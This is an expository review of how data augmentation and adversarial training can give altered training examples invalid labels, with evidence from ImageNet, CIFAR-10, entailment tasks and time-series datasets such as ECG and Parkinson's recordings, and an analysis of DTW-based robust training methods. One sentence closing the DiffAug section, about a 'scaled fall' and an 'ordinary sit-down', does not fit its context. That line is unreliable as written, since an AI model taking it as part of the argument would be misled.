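| EDA with copied labels | 58.33 | 77.38 |
| EDA, invalid copies replaced by originals | 59.39 | 80.75 |
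| EDA, invalid labels corrected | 61.07 | 83.39 |

Replacing the invalid copies reversed about a third of the drop in score for ALBERT and three quarters for DeBERTa. Correcting their labels instead reversed nearly all of the drop for ALBERT and raised DeBERTa's score above its level without augmentation.

The gain from correcting invalid labels is probably larger than the damage they had done, because the corrected copies are also useful new examples. A copy that differs only slightly from the original but has a different correct label shows the model which words matter. In a separate experiment on the same task, Zhou and colleagues edited examples by hand. Small edits that changed the correct label raised the score from 68.11 to 76.05, while edits that preserved it gave a score of 67.63.

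Replacement is a cleaner comparison, but it removes garbled sentences as well as wrong labels. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their judgements were subjective, and they marked every incomprehensible copy as "not entailment". The scores for EDA have no error bars. In the experiment with hand-made edits, the score without augmentation had a standard deviation of 3.28 points between repeats, so the differences for ALBERT could be due to chance. The six-point gain from correcting DeBERTa's labels is harder to attribute to chance.

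### Losses in single classes

Average accuracy over all classes can hide the damage if it is greatest near the borders between classes. Balestriero and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random crops and varied the minimum share of the image each crop kept. Lowering this minimum from 100% to 8% raised average accuracy but reduced accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. These figures are averages over 20 networks.

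For 4.5% of the 1,000 classes, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that cropping had helped at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, it did so for 2.6%. Chance alone would produce rejections for at most about 1% of classes at 99% confidence, so cropping did fail to help some classes. Rejections were rarer in newer types of network. At 95% confidence, they covered 1.0% of classes for a vision transformer and 0.1% for a ConvNeXt.

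The damage can also carry over to other tasks. When Balestriero and colleagues reused the ImageNet networks to identify species in another dataset, a network trained without random crops reached 70% accuracy on one species, while one trained with random crops reached 30%.

One paper suggests that the same crop preserves the label for some classes and not for others. It tested this by giving crops to six trained networks. Some classes remained recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognise once the crop kept less than about half. A network's failure to recognise a crop doesn't prove that the crop's label is invalid, but the same classes were sensitive to cropping in all six networks.

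Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, point out that invalid labels in one class often lower accuracy on a different class. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". The network then learns to answer "car" for pictures of wheels, so accuracy falls on "wheel". In the formula above, "car" is class A and "wheel" is class B.

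This explains why an obvious repair had failed. Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that suffered, but accuracy on those classes still fell as the crops of other classes became tighter. Leaving the wheels uncropped does nothing about the mislabelled pieces of cars, and it removes the correctly labelled close-ups of wheels that would have competed with them. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the classes that the network had started to predict wrongly, such as "car":

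| Cropping policy | Accuracy on all classes | Accuracy on the 50 most affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Crops down to 8% for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% |
| No random crops for classes that suffer | 76.11% | 43.02% |
| Milder crops for 50 wrongly predicted classes | 76.68% | 56.34% |
| Crops down to 60% for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% |

Using milder crops only for the classes that the classifier wrongly predicts raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.4 points and lowered the average only slightly, which supports the explanation. But this was less than half the gain from using milder crops for every class.

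Much of the apparent harm comes from the test labels, not from training. Many ImageNet photographs fit several classes but have only one label. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted any label that human annotators had judged plausible as correct, the average accuracy loss on the 50 most affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. The apparent loss on "barn spider" came from the single labels, since under the multiple labels its accuracy was highest with the tightest crops.

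They also sorted the confusions in the most affected classes, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable. About 53% were between similar things, such as frying pans and woks, and 21% were between things that often appear together, such as academic gowns and mortarboards. Another 16% were between classes with practically the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and 10% were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows. A crop showing only the mortarboard but labelled "academic gown" clearly has an invalid label, whereas confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses" is hardly a mistake.

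*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports that mixing methods also affect classes unevenly. However, a drop in accuracy on a single class doesn't prove that labels are invalid. Balestriero and colleagues found similar drops from weight decay, which penalises large weights in the network and doesn't alter any training example.

### Overfitting in adversarial training

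During adversarial training, accuracy under attack often rises for a while and then falls, even though the training loss keeps improving. This is called robust overfitting. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, attribute it to the labels that altered examples inherit from their sources.

Their notion of label noise includes more than invalid labels. Suppose the true probability of "cat" falls from 100% to 90% in every altered photograph. "Cat" is still the best single label, but a tenth of the copied labels count as wrong, because labels drawn from the true probabilities would name another class a tenth of the time. Slight changes to every example can therefore add up to a lot of noise.

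Dong and colleagues derive a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, $p_e$. They start with an attack that follows the gradient of the true class probabilities. Apart from a term that vanishes in large datasets, the bound is

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the radius, and $q$ is the average true probability of the labels in the original dataset. $L$ limits how quickly the true probability can change with the input. $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability within the radius. For small radii, the bound grows with the radius and with the ambiguity of the original examples. If every original example clearly belongs to one class, $q$ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A version for attacks on a real classifier has more error terms.

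Their experiments fit this account. They altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with an adversarial search, then trained a network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. Overfitting was clear when the search radius was large, but not when the network was trained on the original photographs. Gaussian noise caused no overfitting, even when it was strong enough to produce a comparable test error, so disturbing the inputs is not enough on its own to cause it. In adversarial training itself, robust overfitting was weaker with smaller radii and with less ambiguous photographs.

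The comparison with Gaussian noise doesn't completely isolate the effect of the labels. An adversarial search also adds patterns that networks associate with other classes, whether or not a person would see any change. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid labels for only about 7% of the attacked CIFAR-10 test photographs, so most of the label noise may consist of smaller changes in the class probabilities.

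Dong and colleagues also changed the labels directly. With copied labels, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from a peak of 47.35% to a final 41.42%. With soft labels based on the predictions of an adversarially trained network, it fell only from 49.05% to 48.80%. The drop also almost disappeared on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, although soft labels can also reduce overfitting by discouraging extreme confidence.

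### Unequal classes in adversarial training

Adversarial training also affects some classes much more than others. *GF-Score* (2026) reviews earlier measurements showing that accuracy under attack can differ by over 30 percentage points between classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) attributes this to some classes being closer in meaning than others, combined with a training objective that averages the loss over all examples. If every class has the same radius, copies of cats are more likely to end up among dogs than among lorries. But even if every label were valid, cats would be harder to separate from dogs than from lorries under attack.

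In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) found that adversarial training on ImageNet raised the average error on undisturbed photographs from 20.9% to 32.2%, and the standard deviation of error across classes from 15.7 to 17.8 points. The standard deviation still rose, from 12.8 to 15.2 points, when they accepted several plausible labels per photograph, so ambiguous test labels don't explain the wider spread.

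They then added an entry to each training label to record that the photograph had been altered, and gave this entry 3% of the weight. The average error on undisturbed photographs fell to 26.7% and the standard deviation to 16.8 points. Under attack, the average error fell from 70.3% to 32.7%. These gains show that the form of the label matters, but not that invalid labels had caused the problem, because the new labels still include the source's class. They tested robustness with only one type of attack, so some of the improvement under attack may come from gradients that misdirect the attack's search.

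### Copies that look damaged

Invalid labels may do less harm if the altered copies don't look like real examples of any class. *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) adds a random amount of noise to a photograph and removes it with a single step of a diffusion model. The result is roughly an average of all the pictures that could have produced the noisy one, so it gets blurrier as the noise increases. After heavy noise, some copies of a dog photograph look more like buildings, but they keep the label "dog".

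Sastry and colleagues argue that the classifier can use the poor quality of such copies as a cue, lowering its confidence on blurry pictures without becoming less confident on sharp ones. In the formula, these copies land where $b$ is close to zero, so their labels conflict with few genuine examples. A sharp picture of a building labelled "dog" would offer no such cue, so the team avoided removing the noise in many steps, which would have produced more realistic pictures.

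The measurements support part of this argument. Networks trained with DiffAug were less confident than networks trained without it on copies made with heavy noise. Clean accuracy hardly changed. A ResNet-50 went from 76.15% to 75.95%, while its accuracy on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C rose from 17.87% to 20.87%.

They also took a network trained with AugMix and trained it for ten more passes with light noise, heavy noise or both:

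| Further training | Undisturbed photographs | Most severe corruptions | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix only | 77.57% | 27.14% | 40.70% |
| With DiffAug, light noise | 77.25% | 26.93% | 41.21% |
| With DiffAug, heavy noise | 77.38% | 30.29% | 40.11% |
| With DiffAug, full range | 77.34% | 29.47% | 40.98% |

Heavy noise should produce more invalid labels, but it lowered clean accuracy no more than light noise did and helped much more against corruptions. It slightly reduced accuracy, however, on the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R.

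This tolerance has limits. A vision transformer lost significant accuracy on clean images when Sastry and colleagues trained it on DiffAug copies without mixup or label smoothing, both of which soften the labels. They also did not count the invalid labels or test realistic pictures of the wrong class, so they did not make the comparison central to their argument. A scaled fall would be an invalid example of the harmful kind if its trace looks like an ordinary sit-down.

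### Losing accuracy with correct labels

A fall in clean accuracy after augmentation does not by itself show that labels are invalid. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show that augmentation can increase error in linear regression even when every added example has exactly the right target.

Suppose an input has three numbers and the true target is the sum of the first and third, so the true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$. The only training example is $(0,0,1)$, with target 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the method picks the one with the smallest squared length, $(0,0,1)$. The first weight is then wrong by 1, and the other two are right.

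If we add the example $(1,1,0)$ with its correct target, 1, the first two weights must add up to 1. The shortest solution makes them equal, which gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. This halves the error in the first weight, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5.

The effect on test error depends on how much each input varies. Let the inputs be uncorrelated, and let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the mean squares of the first two. Adding the correct example changes the expected squared error from $\lambda_1$ to $0.25\lambda_1 + 0.25\lambda_2$, which is an increase whenever $\lambda_2 > 3\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 9$, the error rises from 1 to 2.5. Two further examples that determined all the weights would reduce the error to zero.

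More data can therefore help separate the two causes. If a developer collects more examples in the same proportions and augments them the same way, $a/(a+b)$ stays the same, so the harm from invalid labels should persist. But the harm in the regression example disappears with enough data. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that at least part of the gap comes from limited data.

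They then added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, using an ordinarily trained network to label them. Adversarial training on the larger set raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. The altered copies still inherited the labels of the photographs they were made from, so correcting invalid labels can't explain the improvement. But clean accuracy was still below the 95.2% that ordinary training reached without the extra photographs, and invalid labels could explain some of that gap. The same two explanations are possible for time series, where adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy in Han's experiments.

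## Why are time series especially exposed to invalid labels?

Invalid labels are harder to notice in time series than in photographs, and they may also be more common. The strength or timing of a signal may define its class. The datasets are usually small, and the distance measures used to limit alterations are a poor guide to whether two signals mean the same thing.

### Labels that don't come from the trace

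In *Data Augmentation for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Ilbert, Hoang and Zhang (2024) point out that people can see whether an altered picture still fits its label, but can hardly tell with an altered sensor signal. The label often didn't come from the signal, so more practice at reading signals wouldn't always help. For example, Pichler, Goschenhofer and colleagues recorded 8,661 minutes of wrist movement from 30 patients with Parkinson's disease, while a specialist in movement disorders accompanied the patients and rated their condition every minute. The labels therefore describe the patients' condition, for which the recorded movement is only indirect evidence.

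Um and colleagues, who trained a network to distinguish slowed movement from involuntary movement, list several ways the trace and the label can disagree. A patient may hold on to a chair to suppress an involuntary movement, which keeps the wrist still while the expert sees the symptom elsewhere in the body. A patient with slowed movement may wave or have a tremor, and the trace then fluctuates as it would in involuntary movement.

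This makes it hard to tell whether added noise has made a label invalid. Suppose a developer adds noise to a quiet recording labelled "slowed movement". The copy could pass for involuntary movement, which would make the label invalid, or for slowed movement with a tremor, which would leave it valid. The specialist could settle the question for a real recording by looking at the patient, but no patient produced the altered signal.

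Altered series are also hard to check. Tramèr and colleagues could ask 40 people to name altered digits because anyone can read a digit. *AimTS* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that only medical professionals can reliably tell from an epilepsy recording whether somebody is healthy.

### Strength, timing and order

Darkening a photograph of a cat doesn't make the label "cat" wrong, but weakening the signal in a recording of a fall may make it a recording of someone sitting down. Labels for heart recordings (ECGs) are even easier to invalidate. A normal heartbeat appears as a small P wave, then a sharp spike called the QRS complex, then a rounded T wave. An upside-down T wave is a sign of a heart attack. Chen and colleagues show a healthy person's recording in which added noise has inverted the T wave, so the copy resembles a heart attack patient's recording more closely than the original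 did. The label "healthy" is then doubtful at best. In motion data, they note, the same kind of noise may not change the activity.

One illustration doesn't show how often noise does this, and weak noise seems much safer. Across six ECG datasets, a ResNet trained with Iwana and Uchida's slight noise ranked better on average than the same network trained with any of 11 other augmentation methods or with no augmentation. But noise is not always harmless for motion data, since it may have mimicked involuntary movement in the Parkinson's recordings.

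Changes in timing can likewise be safe for one task and unsafe for another. In the Parkinson's data a symptom can occur at any point in the one-minute window, so moving it shouldn't change the label. Cutting the window into segments and shuffling them raised accuracy from 77.54% to 81.16%, and smooth time warping raised it to 82.00%. But *Empirical Study of Mix-based Data Augmentation Methods in Physiological Time Series Data* (Guo, Yang and Sano, 2023) says that rotation, shuffling and warping can be more harmful to ECGs, because the waves of a heartbeat have a fairly fixed order, width and strength. A shuffled ECG may have a T wave with no QRS complex before it.

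Cropping can remove the event that the label describes. When Um and colleagues tried crops that kept only a third of each one-minute window, accuracy fell to 73.58%. They had removed all recordings without symptoms from the dataset, so a crop that showed no symptoms belonged to neither class. The network also fitted only 65.77% of its training data, compared with at least 94% for every other augmentation. This would be expected if many crops didn't show the symptom they were labelled with. But losing two thirds of each window could lower accuracy even if every label were valid.

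Some alterations of ECGs are risky for reasons only a specialist would think of. *Angular Gaussian Supervised Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Electrocardiogram Arrhythmia Diagnosis* (2026) notes that much of the QRS complex's energy lies between 7 and 25 cycles per second, so changing those frequencies may alter the shape that doctors read. Nemati (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Data Augmentation for Clinical ECG Classification with STAR*, warns that crops, large shifts and added noise can hide or displace the landmarks of a heartbeat. Nemati also explains that the 12 channels of a clinical ECG record the heart from different angles, which helps doctors locate damage. Swapping channels could therefore make damage in one region look like damage in another.

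Developers still use such alterations on medical data. *Revitalizing Medical Time Series with Vision-Informed Retrieval* (2026) draws one of six operations for each training example, including reversing the series, shuffling its channels and suppressing random frequency bands. The stated reason is that these operations imitate nuisances common in clinical recordings and preserve the shapes that matter for the label. That is plausible for noise and missing values but less so for reversal, which puts each heartbeat's T wave before its QRS complex, an order no heart produces.

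### Small datasets

Iwana and Uchida point out that only 12 of the 128 datasets in the UCR archive have more than 1,000 training series. A small dataset doesn't by itself make the labels of altered copies less valid.

However, a small dataset makes it harder to judge how large an alteration is safe. Suppose real falls peak anywhere from 2 to 4 g with equal probability. On average, the weakest of 1,000 recorded falls will peak at almost exactly 2 g, and the weakest of 10 at about 2.2 g. The classes therefore look further apart in a small sample than they are, and a developer who sets the radius from the smallest observed gap will tend to set it too large.

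The damage is also harder to notice afterwards. If a developer holds back 30 series for testing, each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, so the test can't show a loss of one or two points. Yet developers are most tempted to use augmentation when their datasets are small. In Iwana and Uchida's experiments, the gain from augmentation tended to be larger on smaller training sets for most combinations of network and method. This trend was clearest for ResNet and LSTM-FCN, while for several other networks the size of the training set only weakly predicted the gain.

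### A short delay can look like a large change

Euclidean distance compares two series point by point, so it exaggerates differences in timing. Take a short pulse, the same pulse one step later, and a flat line:

$$a = (0,1,0,0), \qquad b = (0,0,1,0), \qquad c = (0,0,0,0).$$

The distances from the first pulse are

$$\lVert a-b\rVert = \sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41, \qquad \lVert a-c\rVert = \sqrt{1^2} = 1.$$

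If the task is to detect whether a pulse occurred, $b$ belongs to the same class as $a$ and $c$ doesn't, yet $c$ is closer to $a$. Any radius large enough to include the harmless delay also includes the missing pulse, and a radius below 1 excludes both. The maximum norm doesn't help, because under it $b$ and $c$ are both at distance 1 from $a$.

The problem is worst for brief events. Suppose a pulse stays at 1 for $w$ measurements and is delayed by $s$ measurements, where $s$ is at most $w$. The delay changes $s$ values at each end of the pulse, so the delayed copy is $\sqrt{2s}$ away from the original, while a flat line is $\sqrt{w}$ away. The delayed copy is therefore further away than the flat line when $s$ exceeds half of $w$. For example, at 50 measurements per second, an impact that lasts a tenth of a second covers five measurements, so delaying it by three measurements, or 0.06 seconds,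 counts as a bigger change than deleting it.

A delay isn't harmless in every dataset, though. In *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025) scrambled the order of the measurements in 112 UCR datasets, using the same new order for every series in a dataset. This destroys the shape of each series, but measurements from the same time step still line up across series. Over five runs, scrambling caused no drop in accuracy that clearly exceeded the variation between runs for 38 of the datasets with one classifier and 36 with another. In those datasets, the classifiers could apparently rely on the values at particular positions instead of the shape.

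One example is Strawberry, a dataset of light spectra in which each position stands for a wavelength. Moving a peak one step to the right means that the substance responds to a different wavelength, which may well indicate a different class, so it makes sense to compare these spectra point by point. The right distance measure therefore depends on what a position in the series means, which a developer can't tell from the numbers alone.

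### How close the classes are in practice

*Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) compares the distances between classes with the size of standard adversarial changes. In Chlorine Concentration, a dataset with three classes and 166 measurements per series, some series from different classes are within 0.3 of each other in Euclidean distance. A single gradient-sign step moved the inputs by about 0.3 on average. Spread evenly over the series, that change is only about 0.02 per measurement.

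Belkhouja and Doppa found much the same in HAPT, a dataset of recordings of human activities and changes of posture. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that makes the model assign a particular wrong class, changed at least one measurement by 1.5 or more in several series, yet many pairs of series with different labels differ by less than 1.5 at every measurement. The researchers report similar findings for most of the other datasets they used, nine in all.

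*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) examines WISDM, another activity dataset, in which some series of different classes are within a Euclidean distance of 2 of each other. Gradient-sign and projected-gradient attacks needed a radius of at least 2 to fool the classifier on more than 70% of the series.

The time-series classes are much closer together than those in the usual image datasets, relative to the size of the attack. In CIFAR-10, the usual attack radius is about a seventh of the smallest distance between training images of different classes. In the three time-series datasets, the changes were about as large as, or larger than, some of the distances between classes.

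A radius of this size can't guarantee valid labels, because some series lie within that distance of recorded series from another class.

Neither set of measurements shows how many of the altered series really changed class, because neither includes an expert's judgement of them, whereas Tramèr and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues had people look at the altered pictures. It is also unclear how many pairs are this close, since a few unusual recordings or labelling mistakes could produce a small minimum distance, as they did in the dataset of house numbers.

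Whether a change makes a label invalid also depends on its direction. Suppose a series in Chlorine Concentration has a neighbour of another class at a distance of 0.3. A random change of length 0.3 is spread over 166 measurements, so it typically moves the series only about 0.02 along the line between the two, and is as likely to move it away from the neighbour as towards it. Most of the change takes the series off that line, leaving it about 0.42 from the neighbour, further than before. Random noise of this size would therefore seldom turn one series into the other. An attack chooses a direction that raises the classifier's loss, and if the classifier has learned the real difference between the classes, that direction may well lead towards the neighbour. But an attack can also exploit patterns unrelated to that difference.

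Belkhouja and Doppa also found that adversarial training with standard attacks lowered accuracy on undisturbed series, and that the gradient-sign attack lowered it most. They attribute the drop to altered copies that no longer belonged to their original class. The small distances between classes make this explanation more credible than it would be for photographs, but adversarial training can reduce accuracy on undisturbed data even when every label is valid.

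### Twelve methods on 128 datasets

Iwana and Uchida ran the broadest test of random augmentation, using 12 methods on all 128 UCR datasets with six types of neural network. For each method, they added four augmented series for every original one and trained every network for 10,000 updates. They used the same settings for every dataset. The table shows average accuracy for three of the networks. VGG and ResNet are convolutional networks, which detect local patterns, and LSTM-FCN combines a convolutional network with one that has a memory. SPAWNER averages two aligned series of the same class and adds noise.

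| Method | VGG | ResNet | LSTM-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 73.02% | 81.39% | 81.54% |
| Window warping | 75.88% | 82.32% | 79.73% |
| Guided warping, selected teacher | 75.78% | 81.99% | 80.25% |
| Scaling | 73.69% | 81.92% | 80.73% |
| Slicing | 76.33% | 81.51% | 80.30% |
| Weighted averaging | 73.49% | 81.46% | 79.90% |
| Magnitude warping | 74.42% | 81.33% | 79.46% |
| Guided warping, random teacher | 74.51% | 81.25% | 78.55% |
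| Jittering | 74.21% | 80.87% | 79.18% |
| Permutation | 73.75% | 80.67% | 81.25% |
| SPAWNER | 75.77% | 80.47% | 79.06% |
| Time warping | 75.50% | 79.62% | 78.82% |
| Flipping the sign | 71.87% | 78.01% | 78.87% |

For ResNet, only three of the 12 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level: the losses from flipping and time warping and the gain from window warping. The gain was less than one percentage point and, with 12 comparisons, could be due to chance. The loss from flipping is more convincing because flipping lowered average accuracy for all six networks. The archive includes 32 datasets of object outlines, and a flipped outline has notches where the object has bulges. Iwana and Uchida also doubt that adding noise suits outlines, which, unlike sensor readings, are not naturally noisy.

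To explain the differences, they plotted the original and augmented series of one dataset, GunPoint, in two dimensions. Flipping, permutation and time warping made the copies of one class overlap with those of the other. Flipping and time warping were also the two worst methods for ResNet, and permutation was the fourth worst. Methods that extended the classes outwards without mixing them tended to do better.

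This is consistent with invalid labels causing the losses, but it is weak evidence. The plot covers one dataset, while the accuracies are averages over 128 datasets. Classes that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can also be separate in the full data.

Differences between networks also make a change in accuracy a poor measure of how many labels are invalid. Time warping raised VGG's accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered LSTM-FCN's by 2.7. Whether a copy has a valid label doesn't depend on which network trains on it, so invalid labels alone can't explain why the same method helped one network and harmed another. All 12 methods lowered LSTM-FCN's accuracy, and Iwana and Uchida suggest that its design may be unsuited to augmentation.

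Flipping wasn't harmful everywhere. On the six ECG datasets, it ranked among the five best options for four of the six networks, even though it turns every T wave upside down. Perhaps it does little damage there because it also inverts the QRS complex. The flipped copy then looks less like a heart attack patient's recording than it would if only the T wave were inverted, so its label conflicts with fewer genuine examples.

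Iwana and Uchida also looked at how much the series in each dataset differ from one another. They expected augmentation to do worse on datasets where all the series are similar, even across classes, because a small alteration could blur the difference between classes. For most methods and networks, augmentation did help less, or hurt more, on datasets with little variation. But they found a similar pattern for variation within each class, which does not measure the gap between classes.

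The settings may matter as much as the choice of method. Iwana and Uchida used the same time warping strength as the work on Parkinson's disease, where time warping had raised accuracy by 4.5 points. On the UCR archive, it lowered ResNet's average accuracy by 1.8 points, and they suspect that it distorted the series too much. In many of the archive's datasets, such as Strawberry, the position of a value also helps identify the class. Time warping changes these positions, so a setting that imitates natural variation in a patient's movements can remove the differences between two spectra.

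## Do time-series similarity measures keep adversarial examples valid?

A limit on the point-by-point distance between two series can exclude a harmless delay and still allow a change of class. Taha Belkhouja, Janardhan Rao Doppa and colleagues at Washington State University have therefore developed three training methods that measure similarity in other ways. TSA-STAT compares summary statistics of the source and altered series, DTW-AR uses dynamic time warping, and RO-TS uses a distance that accounts for every possible alignment of the two series. All three methods give the altered series the same label as its source, which is valid only if similar series belong to the same class.

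### TSA-STAT: similar statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa call an altered series $x'$ similar to its source $x$ if

$$|S_i(x') - S_i(x)| \le \varepsilon_i \quad\text{for every statistic } S_i,$$

calculated separately for each channel. Their experiments use the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either the skewness (how lopsided the values are) or the kurtosis (how extreme the outlying values are). The root mean square adds little, because its square is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation.

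The method alters each measurement $x_t$ with a small polynomial:

$$x'_t = a_{0,t} + a_{1,t}\,x_t + a_{2,t}\,x_t^2 .$$

Every measurement has its own coefficients, so $a_{0,t}$ alone could turn one series into any other. The polynomial form matters more in a second version of the method, which has to find one set of coefficients that works for many series.

To make a training example, the software does the following:

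1. Pick a wrong class as the target.
2. Adjust the coefficients by gradient descent, for up to 5,000 steps, to reduce the sum of two losses. The classification loss falls as the target's score rises above all other scores, and stops falling once the lead reaches 20. The statistical loss adds up the differences between the statistics of $x'$ and those of $x$.
3. Add the result to the training set with the label of $x$.

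The search therefore makes the statistical differences small but doesn't strictly enforce the limits $\varepsilon_i$.

Belkhouja and Doppa started with nine candidate statistics, including the median and the autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series resembles a delayed copy of itself. They kept the ones that the search could match well on part of the activity dataset WISDM. This criterion selects statistics that are easy to preserve, whether or not they relate to the classes.

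### Dynamic time warping, step by step

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series after stretching them in time to match. An alignment, or path, starts by pairing the first measurements of both series and ends by pairing the last ones. Each step moves forward by one measurement in the first series, the second, or both. DTW is the smallest sum of differences between paired measurements that any path can give.

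There is no need to try every path. Let $V(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ measurements of $x$ with the first $j$ measurements of $z$. Then

$$V(i,j) = \min\big\{V(i-1,j-1),\ V(i-1,j),\ V(i,j-1)\big\} + |x_i - z_j|,$$

and for two series of length $T$, the DTW distance is $V(T,T)$.

Take the pulse $a = (0,1,0,0)$, the delayed pulse $b = (0,0,1,0)$ and the flat line $c = (0,0,0,0)$ again. The recursion gives these costs for $a$ and $b$:

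| | $b_1=0$ | $b_2=0$ | $b_3=1$ | $b_4=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1=0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $a_2=1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3=0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_4=0$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The bottom right entry is 0, so the delay adds no DTW distance. The path with the lowest total pairs $a_1$ with both $b_1$ and $b_2$, then the two pulses, and then the remaining zeros. With the flat line, every path has to pair the pulse with a zero at least once, which makes the distance 1. A DTW limit of 0.5 therefore includes the delayed pulse and excludes the flat line. No Euclidean radius can do this, since the delayed pulse is 1.41 away and the flat line only 1.

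### DTW-AR: random alignment paths

A search that calculated DTW exactly would have to fill in the whole cost table at every step. For the Heartbeat dataset, whose series have 405 measurements in each channel, that is 164,025 entries. Belkhouja and colleagues avoid this in DTW-AR by choosing a random path $P$ in advance and calculating only the cost along it, $\text{dist}_P$, which for Heartbeat involves at most 809 pairs. DTW is the lowest cost of any path, so it can't be larger than $\text{dist}_P$, and a small $\text{dist}_P$ guarantees a small DTW distance.

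The path also determines how the timing changes. If it pairs the source's second measurement with the copy's third, reducing the difference between paired measurements moves the copy's third value towards the source's second, and the pulse shifts one step later. Different paths warp the timing differently, so one source can produce many copies. Belkhouja and colleagues exclude paths that pair a few measurements with very many others, because these produced copies unlike the source.

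The search again aims for a chosen wrong class. It adds these distance terms to the classification loss:

$$\alpha_1\,\text{dist}_P(x,x') - \alpha_2\,\text{dist}_{\text{diag}}(x,x').$$

The diagonal path pairs measurements at the same position, as Euclidean distance does. The method subtracts the distance along this path to favour copies that are far from the source point by point, because standard attacks miss them.

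This subtraction can defeat the purpose of the distance limit. In training, $\alpha_1$ ranged from 0.1 to 1 and $\alpha_2$ from 0 to 1. Suppose $\alpha_1$ is 0.1, $\alpha_2$ is 1, and the search raises all $T$ measurements by a large amount $K$. The first term grows by at most about $0.2\,TK$, while the second falls by about $TK$. The loss then keeps falling as the copy moves away from its source, until the search runs out of steps. This doesn't happen with equal weights, because a path is never shorter than the diagonal.

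### RO-TS: all alignments at once

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, build the distance into the min-max objective as a penalty. For every training series $x_i$, RO-TS looks for a change $\delta_i$ that maximises

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big) - \lambda\,D(x_i,\,x_i+\delta_i),$$

while training lowers the loss on the altered series. The distance $D$ comes from the global alignment kernel, which adds up a contribution from every path $\pi$:

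$$D(x,z) = -\nu\,\log\sum_{\pi}\exp\!\big(-\text{dist}_\pi(x,z)/\nu\big).$$

Paths with the smallest total distance contribute most. As $\nu$ approaches zero, only the path with the smallest total distance matters, and $D$ approaches DTW. The sum has a smooth gradient, whereas DTW can switch abruptly from one path to another.

Two series of four measurements have 63 possible alignments, and two series of 30 have more than $10^{20}$. A table like the one above can sum over all of them, but we would have to recalculate it at every step. RO-TS instead samples a few alignments and keeps a running average of the sum for each training series. It also stores each series' current change $\delta_i$ and improves it a little each time it returns to that series, so it never has to restart the search. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, the error of the running average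 shrinks as training converges.

The choice of $\nu$ can undo the advantage of DTW. For the four-point series, $\nu = 0.2$ gives a distance of −0.01 from the pulse to its delayed copy and 0.27 to the flat line, so the delayed copy is correctly ranked as closer. The distance can be negative because many paths contribute to it. With $\nu = 1$, the distances are −2.19 and −2.82, so the flat line is now closer. It is also closer to the pulse than the pulse is to itself, at −2.62, because many alignments with the flat line have a small total distance. A search with this setting would penalise deleting an event less than delaying it.

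### Effects on accuracy

Belkhouja and Doppa tested TSA-STAT on nine datasets with three convolutional networks and averaged the results over ten runs. Unlike training with standard attacks, training with TSA-STAT did not lower accuracy overall on unaltered test series, and it raised accuracy on some datasets. Accuracy rose from 90% to 97% on Synthetic Control for the network used to generate the altered series, and from 83% to 96% on Chlorine Concentration for a different network.

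Belkhouja and Doppa single out these two gains from 27 combinations of network and dataset, so the gains are not typical. The comparison with standard attacks also depends on the radius, and a smaller radius might have done less harm on datasets whose classes lie close together.

The most informative comparison for DTW-AR is with random warping, which deletes random measurements and stretches the rest back to the original length. The table shows accuracy on undisturbed test series. The last column is for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test series the class of the training series closest to it by DTW distance.

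| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random warping | DTW-AR | Nearest neighbour by DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 40% | 42% | 42% | 38% |
| Epilepsy | 95% | 90% | 98% | 56% |
| ERing | 94% | 90% | 96% | 85% |
| Heartbeat | 70% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
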